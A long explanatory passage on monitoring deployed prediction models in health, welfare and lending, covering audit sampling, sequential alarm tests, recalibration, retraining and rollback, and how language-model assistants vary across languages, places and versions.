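Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 cases are routine, with an error rate of 2%, and 2,000 have scores close to the threshold, with an error rate of 30%. The overall error rate is 7.6%. The margin of error for 200 checks depends on how staff divide them:

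| Choice of cases | Routine cases checked | Borderline cases checked | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all cases | About 160 | About 40 | 3.7 points |
| In proportion to group size | 160 | 40 | 3.3 points |
| More from the borderline group | 110 | 90 | 2.8 points |

The last row uses *Neyman allocation*, in which the number of checks in each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. This makes the 200 checks as informative as about 340 random ones. The office doesn't know these standard deviations before the audit, but it can estimate them from a previous audit or from how much the proxy's judgements vary in each group. If the estimate is wrong and both groups have the same error rate, the 110/90 split gives a margin of 4.1 points instead of 3.7, so a moderate mistake doesn't widen the margin much.

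Staff can also select cases more often when the model is more likely to be wrong about them, a method called *importance sampling*. A case with four times the usual chance of selection then counts for a quarter as much in the result. Every case still needs some chance of selection.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested stratified sampling and importance sampling separately and together. With 500 checks on a model that predicts credit default, stratified sampling was 1.11 times as efficient as random sampling, importance sampling 1.02 times and the combination 1.42 times. On a small breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone was slightly less efficient than random sampling, while the combination was 1.65 times as efficient. Stratifying images of handwritten digits by predicted class did not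 improve efficiency.

The gains were largest for models that rarely made mistakes. On a commercial dataset with an error rate of 0.44%, the combination was 6.3 times as efficient as random sampling when each used 500 checks. A random sample of that size would contain only about two errors.

Small groups need extra checks in an audit, as they do in local validation. If 10% of patients have HIV and the error rate is 11%, a random sample of 200 patients gives a margin of error of 14 percentage points for those with HIV. Checking 60 patients with HIV and 140 others instead would cut that margin to 8 points and raise the overall margin only from 4.3 to 4.7 points.

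As a rule of thumb, Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 checked cases per group before relying on the standard formulas. A small clinic may have to combine several months of checks to reach that number for some groups, so it will notice a decline in those groups later than in others.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose an office audits its model every month and tests at the 5% level whether the error rate has passed its limit. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 12 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Over five years it is 95%. An office that tests eight groups of patients separately each month runs 96 tests a year and should expect about five false alarms.

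The office could test at a stricter level, such as 5%/12 each month, which keeps the chance of a false alarm in a year below 5%. But this tests each month separately, so an error rate that is slightly too high month after month may never raise an alarm. For tests on many groups, Dolin and colleagues point to methods that instead limit the share of alarms that are false.

*Sequential tests* accumulate evidence over time and remain valid however often staff look at the results. One type works like a series of fair bets. Suppose the office can tolerate an error rate of 10%. It starts with a total of 1, doubles it each time a checked case is an error, and multiplies it by 8/9 each time the model was right.

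If the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the total does not grow on average. If the office raises an alarm when the total reaches 20, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however long the checks continue. If the error rate doubles to 20%, the total grows by about 4.5% per case on average and reaches 20 after roughly 70 checked cases.

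The multipliers work best for a particular size of change. If the error rate rises only to 15%, this version needs almost 800 checked cases to detect the change, while multipliers of 1.5 and 17/18 would need about 250. An office that doesn't know what size of change to expect can run several versions and raise an alarm when their average reaches 20, which keeps the same guarantee.

A long period of good performance can also delay detection. After 600 checked cases with an error rate of 5%, the total would be so close to zero that a later rise to 20% would take another 1,100 checked cases to detect. The usual remedy is to reset the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Resetting makes false alarms more likely, so the alarm level has to be higher. Cao proves that, with resets, the chance of a false alarm within m checked cases is at most m divided by the alarm level. An office that checks 600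 cases a year and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each year would need a level of 12,000. Detecting a doubling of the error rate would then take a little over 200 checked cases.

### The price in delay

Another form of sequential test is a *confidence sequence*, which gives a new range for the error rate after every audit. With 95% probability, all the ranges contain the true value, so staff can act as soon as an entire range is above the limit. In the version that Merad and colleagues use, the margin of error is at best about 1.7 times as wide as for a single planned analysis. Reaching the same precision therefore takes nearly three times as many checked cases.

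*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to measure the detection delay. At each step, their monitor received one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones, and the images gradually became noisier. The model's error passed the safe limit at step 600. A monitor that used only the labels raised the alarm at about step 800, and one that also used a proxy did so at about step 760. A third monitor, without labels, raised no alarm during the test.

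The proxy therefore shortened the delay by about a fifth. The researchers allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, and a stricter limit would have made every delay longer.

Their monitor tracks the average error since launch, which can hide a recent decline. If a model has an error rate of 8% for 24 months and then 20%, its average since launch doesn't pass 10% until the fifth month at the higher rate, even if staff check every case. Merad and colleagues suggest using only a recent window of results, which makes the monitor respond faster.

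Late outcomes add to the delay. A hospital that predicts deaths within 30 days can't fully assess a patient's score until the 30 days are over. If it checks 50 patients a month, collecting 70 cases takes about six weeks. With the 30-day wait, it would detect a doubling of the error rate about ten weeks after the increase began.

Outcomes that arrive early can also be misleading. A laboratory can report a positive TB culture as soon as bacteria grow, but it can report a negative one only after the full incubation period. If staff calculated last month's results from the cultures reported so far, TB would look much more common than it is. They should group cases by the date the model scored them and wait until nearly all the outcomes for that date are in. A faster proxy can provide an early warning in the meantime, but the correction applied to it will come from older cases and may be out of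 date.

### Using drift alarms to direct the checks

Checking only a small share of cases slows detection further. If a clinic checks every hundredth case, a problem that starts just after a check affects 99 patients before staff examine another outcome. At that rate, the clinic must see 7,000 patients to collect 70 checked cases. Cao shows that no rule based only on past outcomes can avoid this delay in the worst case.

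Drift detectors can help here, even though they can't establish that accuracy has fallen. In Cao's design, a change in the inputs leads staff to check many more cases, but only the outcomes of those checks can raise the alarm. When a harmful change also affected the inputs, the best of three monitors that relied on past outcomes without access to the inputs took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to detect it, with the largest differences at the smallest budgets.

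The design needs a second stream of checks that continues when the inputs look normal, or it would miss changes like the drought. When Cao split the budget equally between the two streams, the monitor detected most of the changes that did not alter the inputs, though more slowly than a monitor that used the whole budget for routine checks.

Monitoring also needs a limit on how many outcomes are checked. In Washington, where the Californian model had become more accurate, the change in inputs caused the monitor to request outcomes for more than 99% of cases. A clinic could instead check a fixed number of extra cases, such as 200, after each drift alarm, and return to its normal rate if they show no loss of accuracy. It could then use data from the new patients as the reference, so that the same harmless change doesn't raise another alarm the following month.

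## When should a model be recalibrated, retrained or withdrawn?

When an audit confirms that a model has lost accuracy, the right response depends on the cause. A fault in the data feed needs a repair. A change in the population may need only a new threshold or recalibrated scores, while a change in the relation between inputs and outcome usually calls for retraining. Misidentifying the cause can make things worse. If a hospital's laboratory system starts recording missing blood results as zero, a model retrained on those records will learn to treat zero as a missing result, and its predictions will be wrong again once someone fixes the fault.

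### Telling a data fault from a real change

Different causes can produce the same change in the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will leave. It may also fall because a link between two database tables has broken and the system fills the gaps with zeros, in which case customers' behaviour hasn't changed.

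Methods that estimate accuracy without outcomes usually assume one of these causes. Importance weighting assumes that the customers changed. Its estimate of the model's F1 score was wrong by 0.01 when that was true, but by 0.16 when the researchers instead simulated a broken link for half the records. In the second case, assuming no change gave a smaller error of 0.09. A method that assumes only the records changed was wrong by 0.41 when the customers changed and by 0.05 when the link was broken.

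Leest and colleagues reproduce both kinds of change on old cases with known outcomes:

1. Use system logs to find which inputs are faulty and how often, such as the share of records that failed to link.
2. Damage the old records in the same way.
3. Weight the old cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on these cases. Its accuracy on them is the estimate of its current accuracy.
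5. Undo one fault and run the model again. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

On 12 TableShift tasks with some inputs missing, this method's estimates of F1 were off by 2.6 points on average, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change.

The researchers also followed the streaming model for 12 weeks with five simulated faults. The most visible fault was not always the most harmful. In week 6, the link to customer profiles failed for many records, but repairing it would have helped little. A wrong list of payment types did more damage. The method missed a sharp fall in accuracy in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. Its weights cannot reproduce a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. In the main tests, the researchers also specified which faults were present, whereas a real office would have to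 identify them.

If the data feed is sound, staff can look for the groups behind a change in the model's predictions. Bewley and colleagues do this with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that divides a total change among several factors. The method averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could have changed.

For example, a model might predict a poverty risk of 10% for urban households, 20% for rural households with irrigated land and 60% for rural households without it. In one year, 40% of households are rural and half of those lack irrigation, so the average predicted risk is 22%. The next year, 60% are rural and three-quarters of those lack irrigation, and the average is 34%. The rise of 12 points divides as follows:

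| Order of the changes | Effect of more rural households | Effect of less irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| Rural share changes first | 6 points | 6 points |
| Irrigation changes first | 8 points | 4 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 points | 5 points |

This example uses a single decision tree, which the method can explain completely. For more complex models, it approximates the model with one tree and reports the remainder as unexplained. Across 250 shifts between US states and years, the unexplained part averaged less than 6%. The method explains changes in predictions, not in accuracy. A rise of 12 points may be correct if poverty has risen. If a drought left the inputs unchanged, the predictions would not change either, and the method would have nothing to explain.

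### The remedies and the labels they need

The table lists the remedies roughly in order of cost, although repairing a national data feed can cost more than changing a threshold.

| Remedy | When it helps | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | Inputs are missing, out of date or wrongly coded | None for the repair, but old labelled cases to estimate the gain |
| Move the threshold | Scores have moved but still rank people well, or capacity has changed | None to keep referrals steady, but about 139 true cases to measure sensitivity to within five points |
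| Recalibrate | Predicted risks are too high or too low | The new frequency of the outcome for label shift, otherwise recent cases across the range of scores |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcome has changed | Often thousands of recent cases (5,000–20,000 households for a proxy means test) |
| Replace | The inputs no longer contain enough information | Outcomes to build a new model, or a local validation of a purchased one |
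| Withdraw | The model does worse than the available alternative | None to suspend it, but a new local validation before it returns |

### Recalibrating when the outcome becomes rarer

Under label shift, an office can correct predicted risks without retraining. Label shift multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as in the earlier comparison of a clinic and a community, so

new odds = old odds × [p_new / (1 − p_new)] / [p_old / (1 − p_old)]

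where p is the prevalence. If prevalence falls from 10% to 5%, the multiplier is (0.05/0.95) / (0.10/0.90), or 0.474. A predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. Multiplying by 0.474 gives 0.203, which is a risk of 0.203/1.203, or 17%.

| Old predicted risk | Corrected risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 80% | 65% |

Halving every risk because prevalence has halved would be wrong, especially for high scores. If the clinic refers everyone with a risk of at least 20%, it can apply that limit to the corrected risks or raise the limit on the old ones to about 35%. Both options refer the same people, but fewer than before, and miss a larger share of cases. If the clinic wants to maintain its sensitivity, it can keep the 20% limit on the old scores.

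The clinic can estimate the new prevalence from an audit sample. It can also use the share of people flagged, as long as sensitivity and specificity haven't changed:

prevalence = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, a flagged share of 33% implies a prevalence of (0.33 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 5%. When prevalence is low, a small error in specificity can change this estimate substantially. If the true specificity were 69%, the estimate would be 3.4%.

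The correction is wrong if the model's predictions already reflect the fall in prevalence. Suppose prevalence drops because the clinic now sees younger patients, and the model uses age. This is covariate shift, so each patient's predicted risk is still right and the average prediction has fallen to 5%. Multiplying the odds by 0.474 would understate every patient's risk.

The single correction also fails if prevalence falls unevenly. Suppose half the patients are under 50, and prevalence drops from 10% to 2% in that group but only to 8% in older patients. Overall prevalence is again 5%. If the disease looks the same as before within each age group, an old score of 30% now means a risk of 7% for a younger patient and 25% for an older one. The single correction gives both 17%.

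Staff can check for such problems by grouping recent cases with known outcomes by age and by old predicted risk. If the multiplier differs between groups by more than chance would explain, they need a more flexible correction. A common one is

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

Label shift is the special case where b is 1 and a is the logarithm of the multiplier, which is −0.75 here. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible still, because it can fit any rule that never gives a lower risk to a higher score. These formulas can't fix a model that ranks people badly, and applying one formula to everyone would not remove the difference between the two age groups.

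### Fixed schedules and triggered updates

*When to Retrain* (2026) reports that many organisations retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because there is little evidence about when another approach would work better. The alternative is to update only when monitoring shows a problem.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared the two approaches on 1.35 million loans. They trained a default-prediction model on loans issued before 2010, then tested four policies on nine yearly batches from 2010 to 2018. Each recalibration had a cost of 1 unit and each retraining a cost of 5. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates.

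| Policy | Updates in nine years | Cost | Average AUC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | None | 0 | 0.608 | 3.5 points |
| Recalibrate every year | 9 recalibrations | 9 | 0.608 | 2.6 points |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 9 retrainings | 45 | 0.661 | 2.5 points |
| Update when triggered | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 12 | 0.641 | 3.2 points |

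The triggered policy achieved about 60% of the improvement in AUC with a single retraining. Yearly recalibration reduced the average calibration error, but the error varied more from year to year than it did without updates, probably because each new correction reflected chance variation in the previous year's loans.

The reported cost of 12 is puzzling, because one retraining and two recalibrations add up to 7 using the study's own figures. The other 5 may be the initial training, which the researchers did not include in the cost of never updating.

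The comparison favours the triggered policy in more important ways. Rahman and Tabassum set its triggers using data from the same nine years on which they tested it, and chose the version that gave the steadiest results within a budget. An office couldn't do this, because it has to set its triggers in advance. Their measure of steadiness also counts an improvement as instability, so a consistently poor model can score well. With only nine years of data, the uncertainty ranges for the four policies overlap.

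The study also assumes that the lender knows each year's defaults before the next year begins, although borrowers often take several years to repay. The results support considering fewer updates when retraining is expensive, but they do not show that triggers work better than a schedule.

The timing of updates can matter as well as their number. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), a cautious policy that learned from delayed outcomes when to retrain did better than a fixed schedule with the same number of updates.

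### What it costs to update a proxy means test

Updating a proxy means test requires fieldwork. Aiken and colleagues put the median cost at about $31 million for re-surveying every household in a registry and $1.3 million for a new consumption survey. They compared these costs with the benefits that go to the wrong households as the test ages.

Their calculation works per registered household, in 2015 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. A re-survey costs $13.31 and a consumption survey $3.33, or $16.64 together. If a ministry does both every n years, the yearly cost is

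16.64 / n + B × average additional targeting error over the n years

where B is the programme's yearly spending on benefits divided by all registered households, including those that receive nothing. The additional error comes from the earlier formula for old models and old records. In the median system that Aiken and colleagues examined, B is $261, which gives:

| Years between updates | Surveys, per year | Benefits lost, per year | Total |
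|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16.64 | $0 | $16.64 |
| 2 | $8.32 | $3.07 | $11.39 |
| 3 | $5.55 | $5.87 | $11.42 |
| 5 | $3.33 | $10.70 | $14.03 |
| 8 | $2.08 | $15.99 | $18.07 |

Updating every two or three years costs least. Ministries typically wait five to eight years, and an eight-year gap costs nearly 60% more. Aiken and colleagues recommend updates every one to three years for ten of the 13 real systems they examined. The exceptions are Ghana, Togo and Benin, which spend the least per registered household and should wait four, six and ten years.

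The calculation behind these intervals treats a misdirected payment as a total loss, but a family just above the cut-off still benefits from the money. If half the value of such payments counts as a benefit, the best interval in the median system becomes four years. It also becomes four years if the test loses accuracy at half the average rate, roughly as in Tanzania, or if a re-survey costs $29 per household, the highest price in the data.

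Other assumptions push the result towards less frequent updates. The calculation gives no extra weight to a poor family that receives no aid. Aiken and colleagues also tried a version with a fixed total budget, in which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household with half the consumption. In that version, even more frequent updates were best.

The calculation may overstate the cost of a consumption survey for some countries. It assumes that a re-survey costs four times as much as a consumption survey, but judging by the national totals, it costs about 24 times as much. The difference is partly because the researchers spread the cost of each consumption survey over a hypothetical registry covering 21% of the country's households. A larger registry doesn't need a larger consumption survey, so the survey costs less per household. Countries with large registries could therefore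 update the model more often, although a new model does little good with old household records.

Money spent on surveys could also pay for larger benefits. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that little earlier research compared the two uses.

A ministry could instead wait for evidence that its test has become worse, but a small survey may not provide it. The consumption surveys in the data cost from about $49 to $298 per household interviewed, so 500 interviews might cost between $25,000 and $150,000. If the programme covers the poorest 30% of households, about 150 of those interviewed would be poor, enough to measure the targeting error to within eight percentage points. At 1.7 points a year, the test could get worse for almost five years before the change exceeded that margin. A fixed schedule therefore suits slow, predictable decay. A drought or recession is a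 reason to check early, with a larger survey of perhaps 2,000 households to narrow the margin to four points.

### Replacing or withdrawing a model

Retraining doesn't help if the inputs no longer contain the necessary information, as with the World Bank poverty models that missed a shock. The office then needs new inputs or a different method.

An agency should compare the alternatives with the old model's current accuracy, not its accuracy at launch. In Burkina Faso, Hillebrecht and colleagues found that a proxy means test was initially 14% more accurate than community targeting, in which residents decide who is poorest. When they compared the same selections with later poverty, community targeting was more accurate.

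Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, tested several methods of finding the poorest 21% of households in southern Bangladesh. A new proxy means test identified 52% of them, mobile phone records 32% and community targeting 26%, compared with 21% by chance. Phone records could still be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' programmes, mainly those with small budgets and many households to screen.

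The Bangladesh result weakens the earlier suggestion that phone records might do better than a six-year-old proxy means test. That suggestion relied on an assumed ten-point gap between the two methods when both are new. In Bangladesh the gap was 20 points, which would take more than ten years to close at the average rate of decay. Phone models also go out of date, as those in Togo did.

An office should withdraw a model when the model does worse than whatever staff would use in its place. An old proxy means test may still be much better than a lottery, while a TB clinic might be able to return to having radiologists read its X-rays. If the harm is immediate, the office can suspend a model before it fully understands what went wrong, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alerts. If the problem affects only one site or group, the office can withdraw the model for that site or group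 and keep using it for the rest.

### How retraining can go wrong

When staff act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes that are later used to retrain it. Suppose 40% of patients with certain symptoms would develop sepsis without early treatment, and the hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. Treatment prevents half the cases, so the records show sepsis in only 20% of these patients. A model retrained on those records will put the risk for similar patients at about 20%, below the threshold. They will no longer receive early treatment, and the sepsis rate will return to 40%.

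The same can happen in welfare. Cash payments raise consumption, so in a new survey recipients' typical characteristics will look less like signs of poverty. A ministry can subtract the payments from recipients' consumption before fitting the model, although this misses indirect effects, such as income from a business started with the money. A hospital should record which patients staff treated because of an alert, and when, so that analysts can allow for the treatment.

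Selective labels are a problem for retraining too. Rahman and Tabassum's data cover only loans that the lender granted, so retraining on them could not show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If an updated model wrongly rejects a new group, later data won't correct the mistake unless the office keeps checking a few of the people the model rejects.

Even with sound outcomes, an update can introduce errors in cases the old model handled well. Guan and colleagues describe *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model that learns from new data gets worse at recognising older patterns, such as those seen in a rare disease or a small group of patients. Developers can reduce this by mixing older cases into the new training data or by limiting how much the update changes the model.

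*A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance* (Follett and Henderson, 2022) proposes a welfare model that starts each update from earlier estimates, which preserves what the previous data showed. If the relation between inputs and outcome has changed sharply, however, the older information may be misleading and should count for less.

A retrained model can be more accurate on average and still make errors that the old model didn't. If the old model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 audited cases and the new one in 80, the new model may have corrected 50 errors and introduced 30. Staff should check whether those 30 come mostly from one district, age group or type of machine, because retraining widened the gaps between groups in some periods of the veterans' hospital study.

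### Trial runs and rollback

Running the old and new models side by side, as software engineers do with new versions, can reveal these errors before the new model affects anyone. An office can then use the new model for a small share of live cases (a *canary release*) and return to the old one if the new model does badly (a *rollback*).

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested an automated version of this process. Their system retrains the model only if a drift detector has raised an alarm, enough recent outcomes are available and accuracy has measurably fallen. If there are signs of drift but the other conditions are not met, it alerts staff and keeps the current model. Each retrained model must pass a two-stage trial.

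After a rollback, the system pauses retraining. If corrupted data caused the rollback, the pause lasts until the data recover or a time limit expires. If the new model performed badly, the system can retrain sooner in an emergency.

The researchers tested the system on 13 data streams, eight of them real and five partly simulated. They counted correct predictions and subtracted a penalty for each action. When the penalty for retraining equalled one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher penalties, the full system did better than periodic retraining, retraining after every drift alarm and doing nothing on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. In the main test with corrupted data, the system rolled back but still did worse than policies that kept retraining.

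While a trial runs, most people continue to receive the outdated model's decisions. This drawback matters most when updates are cheap and frequent, because the next update can soon replace a bad model. A welfare ministry that updates its test every three years could be left with a bad version for much longer, so it has more reason to run a trial.

The office can roll back a model only if it has kept everything that produced the old decisions, including the threshold, any recalibration formula and the code that prepares the inputs. In KwaZulu-Natal, for instance, a clinic that went back from version 7 of the TB software to version 5 but left the threshold at 20 would have sent more than three-quarters of people for laboratory tests.

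The office should also record when each version was in use, what data it was trained on, how it performed for each group and which version made each decision. Staff can then find the people a faulty version scored and review their cases. For purchased software, the contract needs to let the office return to an earlier version. Changes to a medical product may also need a regulator's approval.

Rolling back to the previous model works when the new one is faulty, but not when the population or the economy has changed. In that case, the old model will still be out of date, so the office may need a temporary threshold or manual reviews while it prepares a better replacement.

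## How do language-model services vary between places and over time?

An office often can't roll a chat assistant back to an earlier version, because the assistant's language model normally runs on the servers of a company that can change or retire it.

Chat assistants now answer questions from patients, farmers and people claiming benefits. Their answers are free text, so there is rarely one correct label. For example, two good replies to a parent with a feverish child may have few words in common.

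Testers often handle this with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question with points attached. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, works this way. An answer's score is the points it earns, minus points for errors, divided by the highest possible total. Suppose a rubric awards 9, 6 and 5 points for three criteria and deducts 8 for an error. An answer that meets the first two criteria but makes the error scores (9 + 6 − 8) / 20, or 35%.

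An assistant can fail in a new region because it handles the language badly. It can also write fluently but give facts that are true somewhere else, such as another country's emergency number or another state's eligibility rule. A better model or a translation step may fix language errors, but fixing errors of local fact usually requires giving the assistant local documents.

### Errors of language

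*HealMed* (2026) isolates the effect of language by putting the same 1,000 medical questions to models in nine languages. Two bilingual medical experts checked each translation. Across 14 models, average accuracy on the multiple-choice and text-comparison questions fell in every language other than English:

| Language | Average loss compared with English (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish, Portuguese | 2.1–3.8 |
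| Thai | 5.9 |
| Japanese | 6.1 |
| Chinese | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 15.4 |
| Zulu | 28.9 |

The loss of accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu depended heavily on the model. The five commercial models scored 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in these languages than their average in the other six. Two open models both had an overall accuracy of about 65%, but their gaps were 9.7 and 26.8 points. Models specialised in medicine had gaps of 14 to 21 points. Half of the models' free-text answers in Swahili and 64% of those in Zulu had problems with medical terms, and 31% of the Zulu answers used the wrong language or mixed languages.

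Small models had even more trouble with Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and the Sahel. For *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in matching English and Hausa versions. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one. Five models small enough to run on a local computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, but a leading commercial model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa.

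The small models gave good answers in English, so their poor answers in Hausa came from the language and not from missing medical information. Twelve questions and one commercial model are too few for precise estimates, but the second rater independently found the same gap between the small models and the commercial one.

In Rwanda the loss was much smaller. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, had experts rate answers to community health workers' questions on a five-point scale. Four models scored 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda than in English, but still scored higher than local clinicians. A fifth model, built for medicine, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. The questions differed between the two languages (416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda), which may account for part of the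 small difference in scores.

The gap in performance between languages also depends on the type of task. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), which used Brazilian case reports in Portuguese and English, found a gap only when models had to retrieve a single answer, not when tasks required structured reasoning.

### Errors of local fact

HealMed has the same correct answers in every language, so it can't detect answers that are right in one country and wrong in another. Correct answers can also differ within a country, as they do for SNAP, the main US food assistance programme. Willison (2025), in *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals*, quotes the rule that all applicants in Texas face asset limits, while most in California do not. An assistant therefore needs to ask where someone lives before telling them whether they can get SNAP with $10,000 in the bank.

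Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on SNAP questions, with rubrics that policy experts checked. In the original study, models met 28% of the weighted criteria when they had to answer immediately from memory. Web search raised this to 33%, the chance to ask follow-up questions raised it to 53%, and both together raised it to 58%. The best model on the October 2026 leaderboard scored 77%. Models did worst when the answer depended on the procedures of a state, county or local office, which are often not published online. Average scores ranged from 40% to 85% across states, but the benchmark has 230 questions across 42 states, so chance could explain much of that range.

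A test can also include facts that are wrong for the place where it is used. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) compared a machine translation of 79 HealthBench conversations with a version that doctors had adapted to Japan. One conversation, about chest pain, came from Brazil, and its translated rubric gave nine points for telling the patient to call a Brazilian emergency number. None of the 54 answers from 18 models earned those points, but 48 did in the adapted version, which expected Japan's number, 119.

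The researchers used both rubrics to grade identical answers in conversations that were the same in both versions. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when the grader assessed unchanged criteria twice. The ranking of the models barely changed, so a translated test may be good enough for choosing a model but unreliable for judging which answers are safe.

In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case from India, where HealthBench penalised sound dietary advice because it did not match a list of fish sold in the United States. They also surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States on whether medical answers should be the same in every language. Anthropologists favoured adapting the answers, while medical and language-technology professionals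 were divided. Testers can avoid part of this dispute by separating questions that have one answer everywhere, such as how a drug works, from those where guidelines differ.

Stating the location in the prompt may help. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, told five models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines. Kenyan family physicians gave the best model 4.86 out of 5 for attention to local conditions, compared with 4.33 for local clinicians. However, all the answers were in English, and a panel can't tell from reading them whether a particular rural clinic has the recommended drug.

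There is less evidence on farm advice, even though one service, Farmer.Chat, has answered over 1.5 million queries in four countries. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes a test set of 114 questions with answers from agronomists in Kenya and India. The test set can reveal a wrong planting date, but because it is in English, it can't measure how much worse the advice gets when farmers ask in their own language.

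An office can separate the two kinds of error by asking each question in English and in the local language, naming the same district both times. If both answers are wrong in the same way, the model probably lacks the local fact. If only the local-language answer is wrong, language is the likely cause.

### Changes to hosted models

A hosted model's behavior can change within months. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved.

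The first version of the study used only prime numbers. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a test with 500 composite numbers, in which the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". When only primes are tested, this change looks like a severe loss of ability. Critics also objected that the coding test partly measured formatting, because code failed if it didn't run exactly as the model returned it. Both objections concern the model's ability, but its behaviour still changed, which can be enough to break a service that relies on it.

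*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways a language-model service can change over time. In *version drift*, the model stays the same but the provider changes its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model offered under a given name. Either can make an earlier test result out of date, with no sign of this in the result itself. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists possible effects on a service, including lower accuracy, refusals of requests the model used to accept, and output that other software can no longer read.

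A newer model can also be worse for a particular service. On the SNAP leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5% and GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%. With about 230 questions, the first difference could be due to chance, but the second is less likely to be. GPT-6 Sol also cost less than a third as much per test as GPT-5.6 Sol, so an office that compared only prices would have favored the newer model.

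Over a longer period, models have become better at some benefits questions. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino tested about 45 models on the question about $10,000 in savings and found large improvements.

Health advice in real use shows a different trend. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and used another company's model to rate the safety of the answers. The share rated high-risk rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. The rise remained after adjusting for country and type of question. However, people may still have asked harder questions as they came to trust the service, and the ratings measure risk, not actual harm.

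### The model, the documents and the questions

Many public assistants search a collection of official documents and give the relevant passages to the model, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Their accuracy can therefore change when the model, the documents or the questions people ask change.

Documents go out of date when rules change, and a search may still find the old page. In the SNAP study, models scored lower on recent changes to immigrants' eligibility than on new work requirements, possibly because people had discussed the work requirements more online.

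The mix of questions affects comparisons between countries as well as over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rated similar shares of health conversations as high-risk in Nigeria (20.6%) and Brazil (22.3%), although the mix of topics differed. General health information, the safest of the common topics, made up 49% of conversations in Nigeria but only 28% in Brazil. Answers about symptoms and existing conditions were high-risk 33–48% of the time, compared with 8–12% for general information.

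An office can separate the three causes by changing one at a time. In this invented example, a benefits assistant gets worse between January and July:

| Model | Documents | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | Fixed set | 88% |
| July | January | Fixed set | 85% |
| July | July | Fixed set, with answers updated for new rules | 80% |
| July | July | Random sample from July | 74% |

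The new model accounts for three points of the loss, the documents and rules for five, and the new questions for six. To make this comparison, the office needs a dated copy of its documents and the graded answers from January, since the January model may no longer exist.

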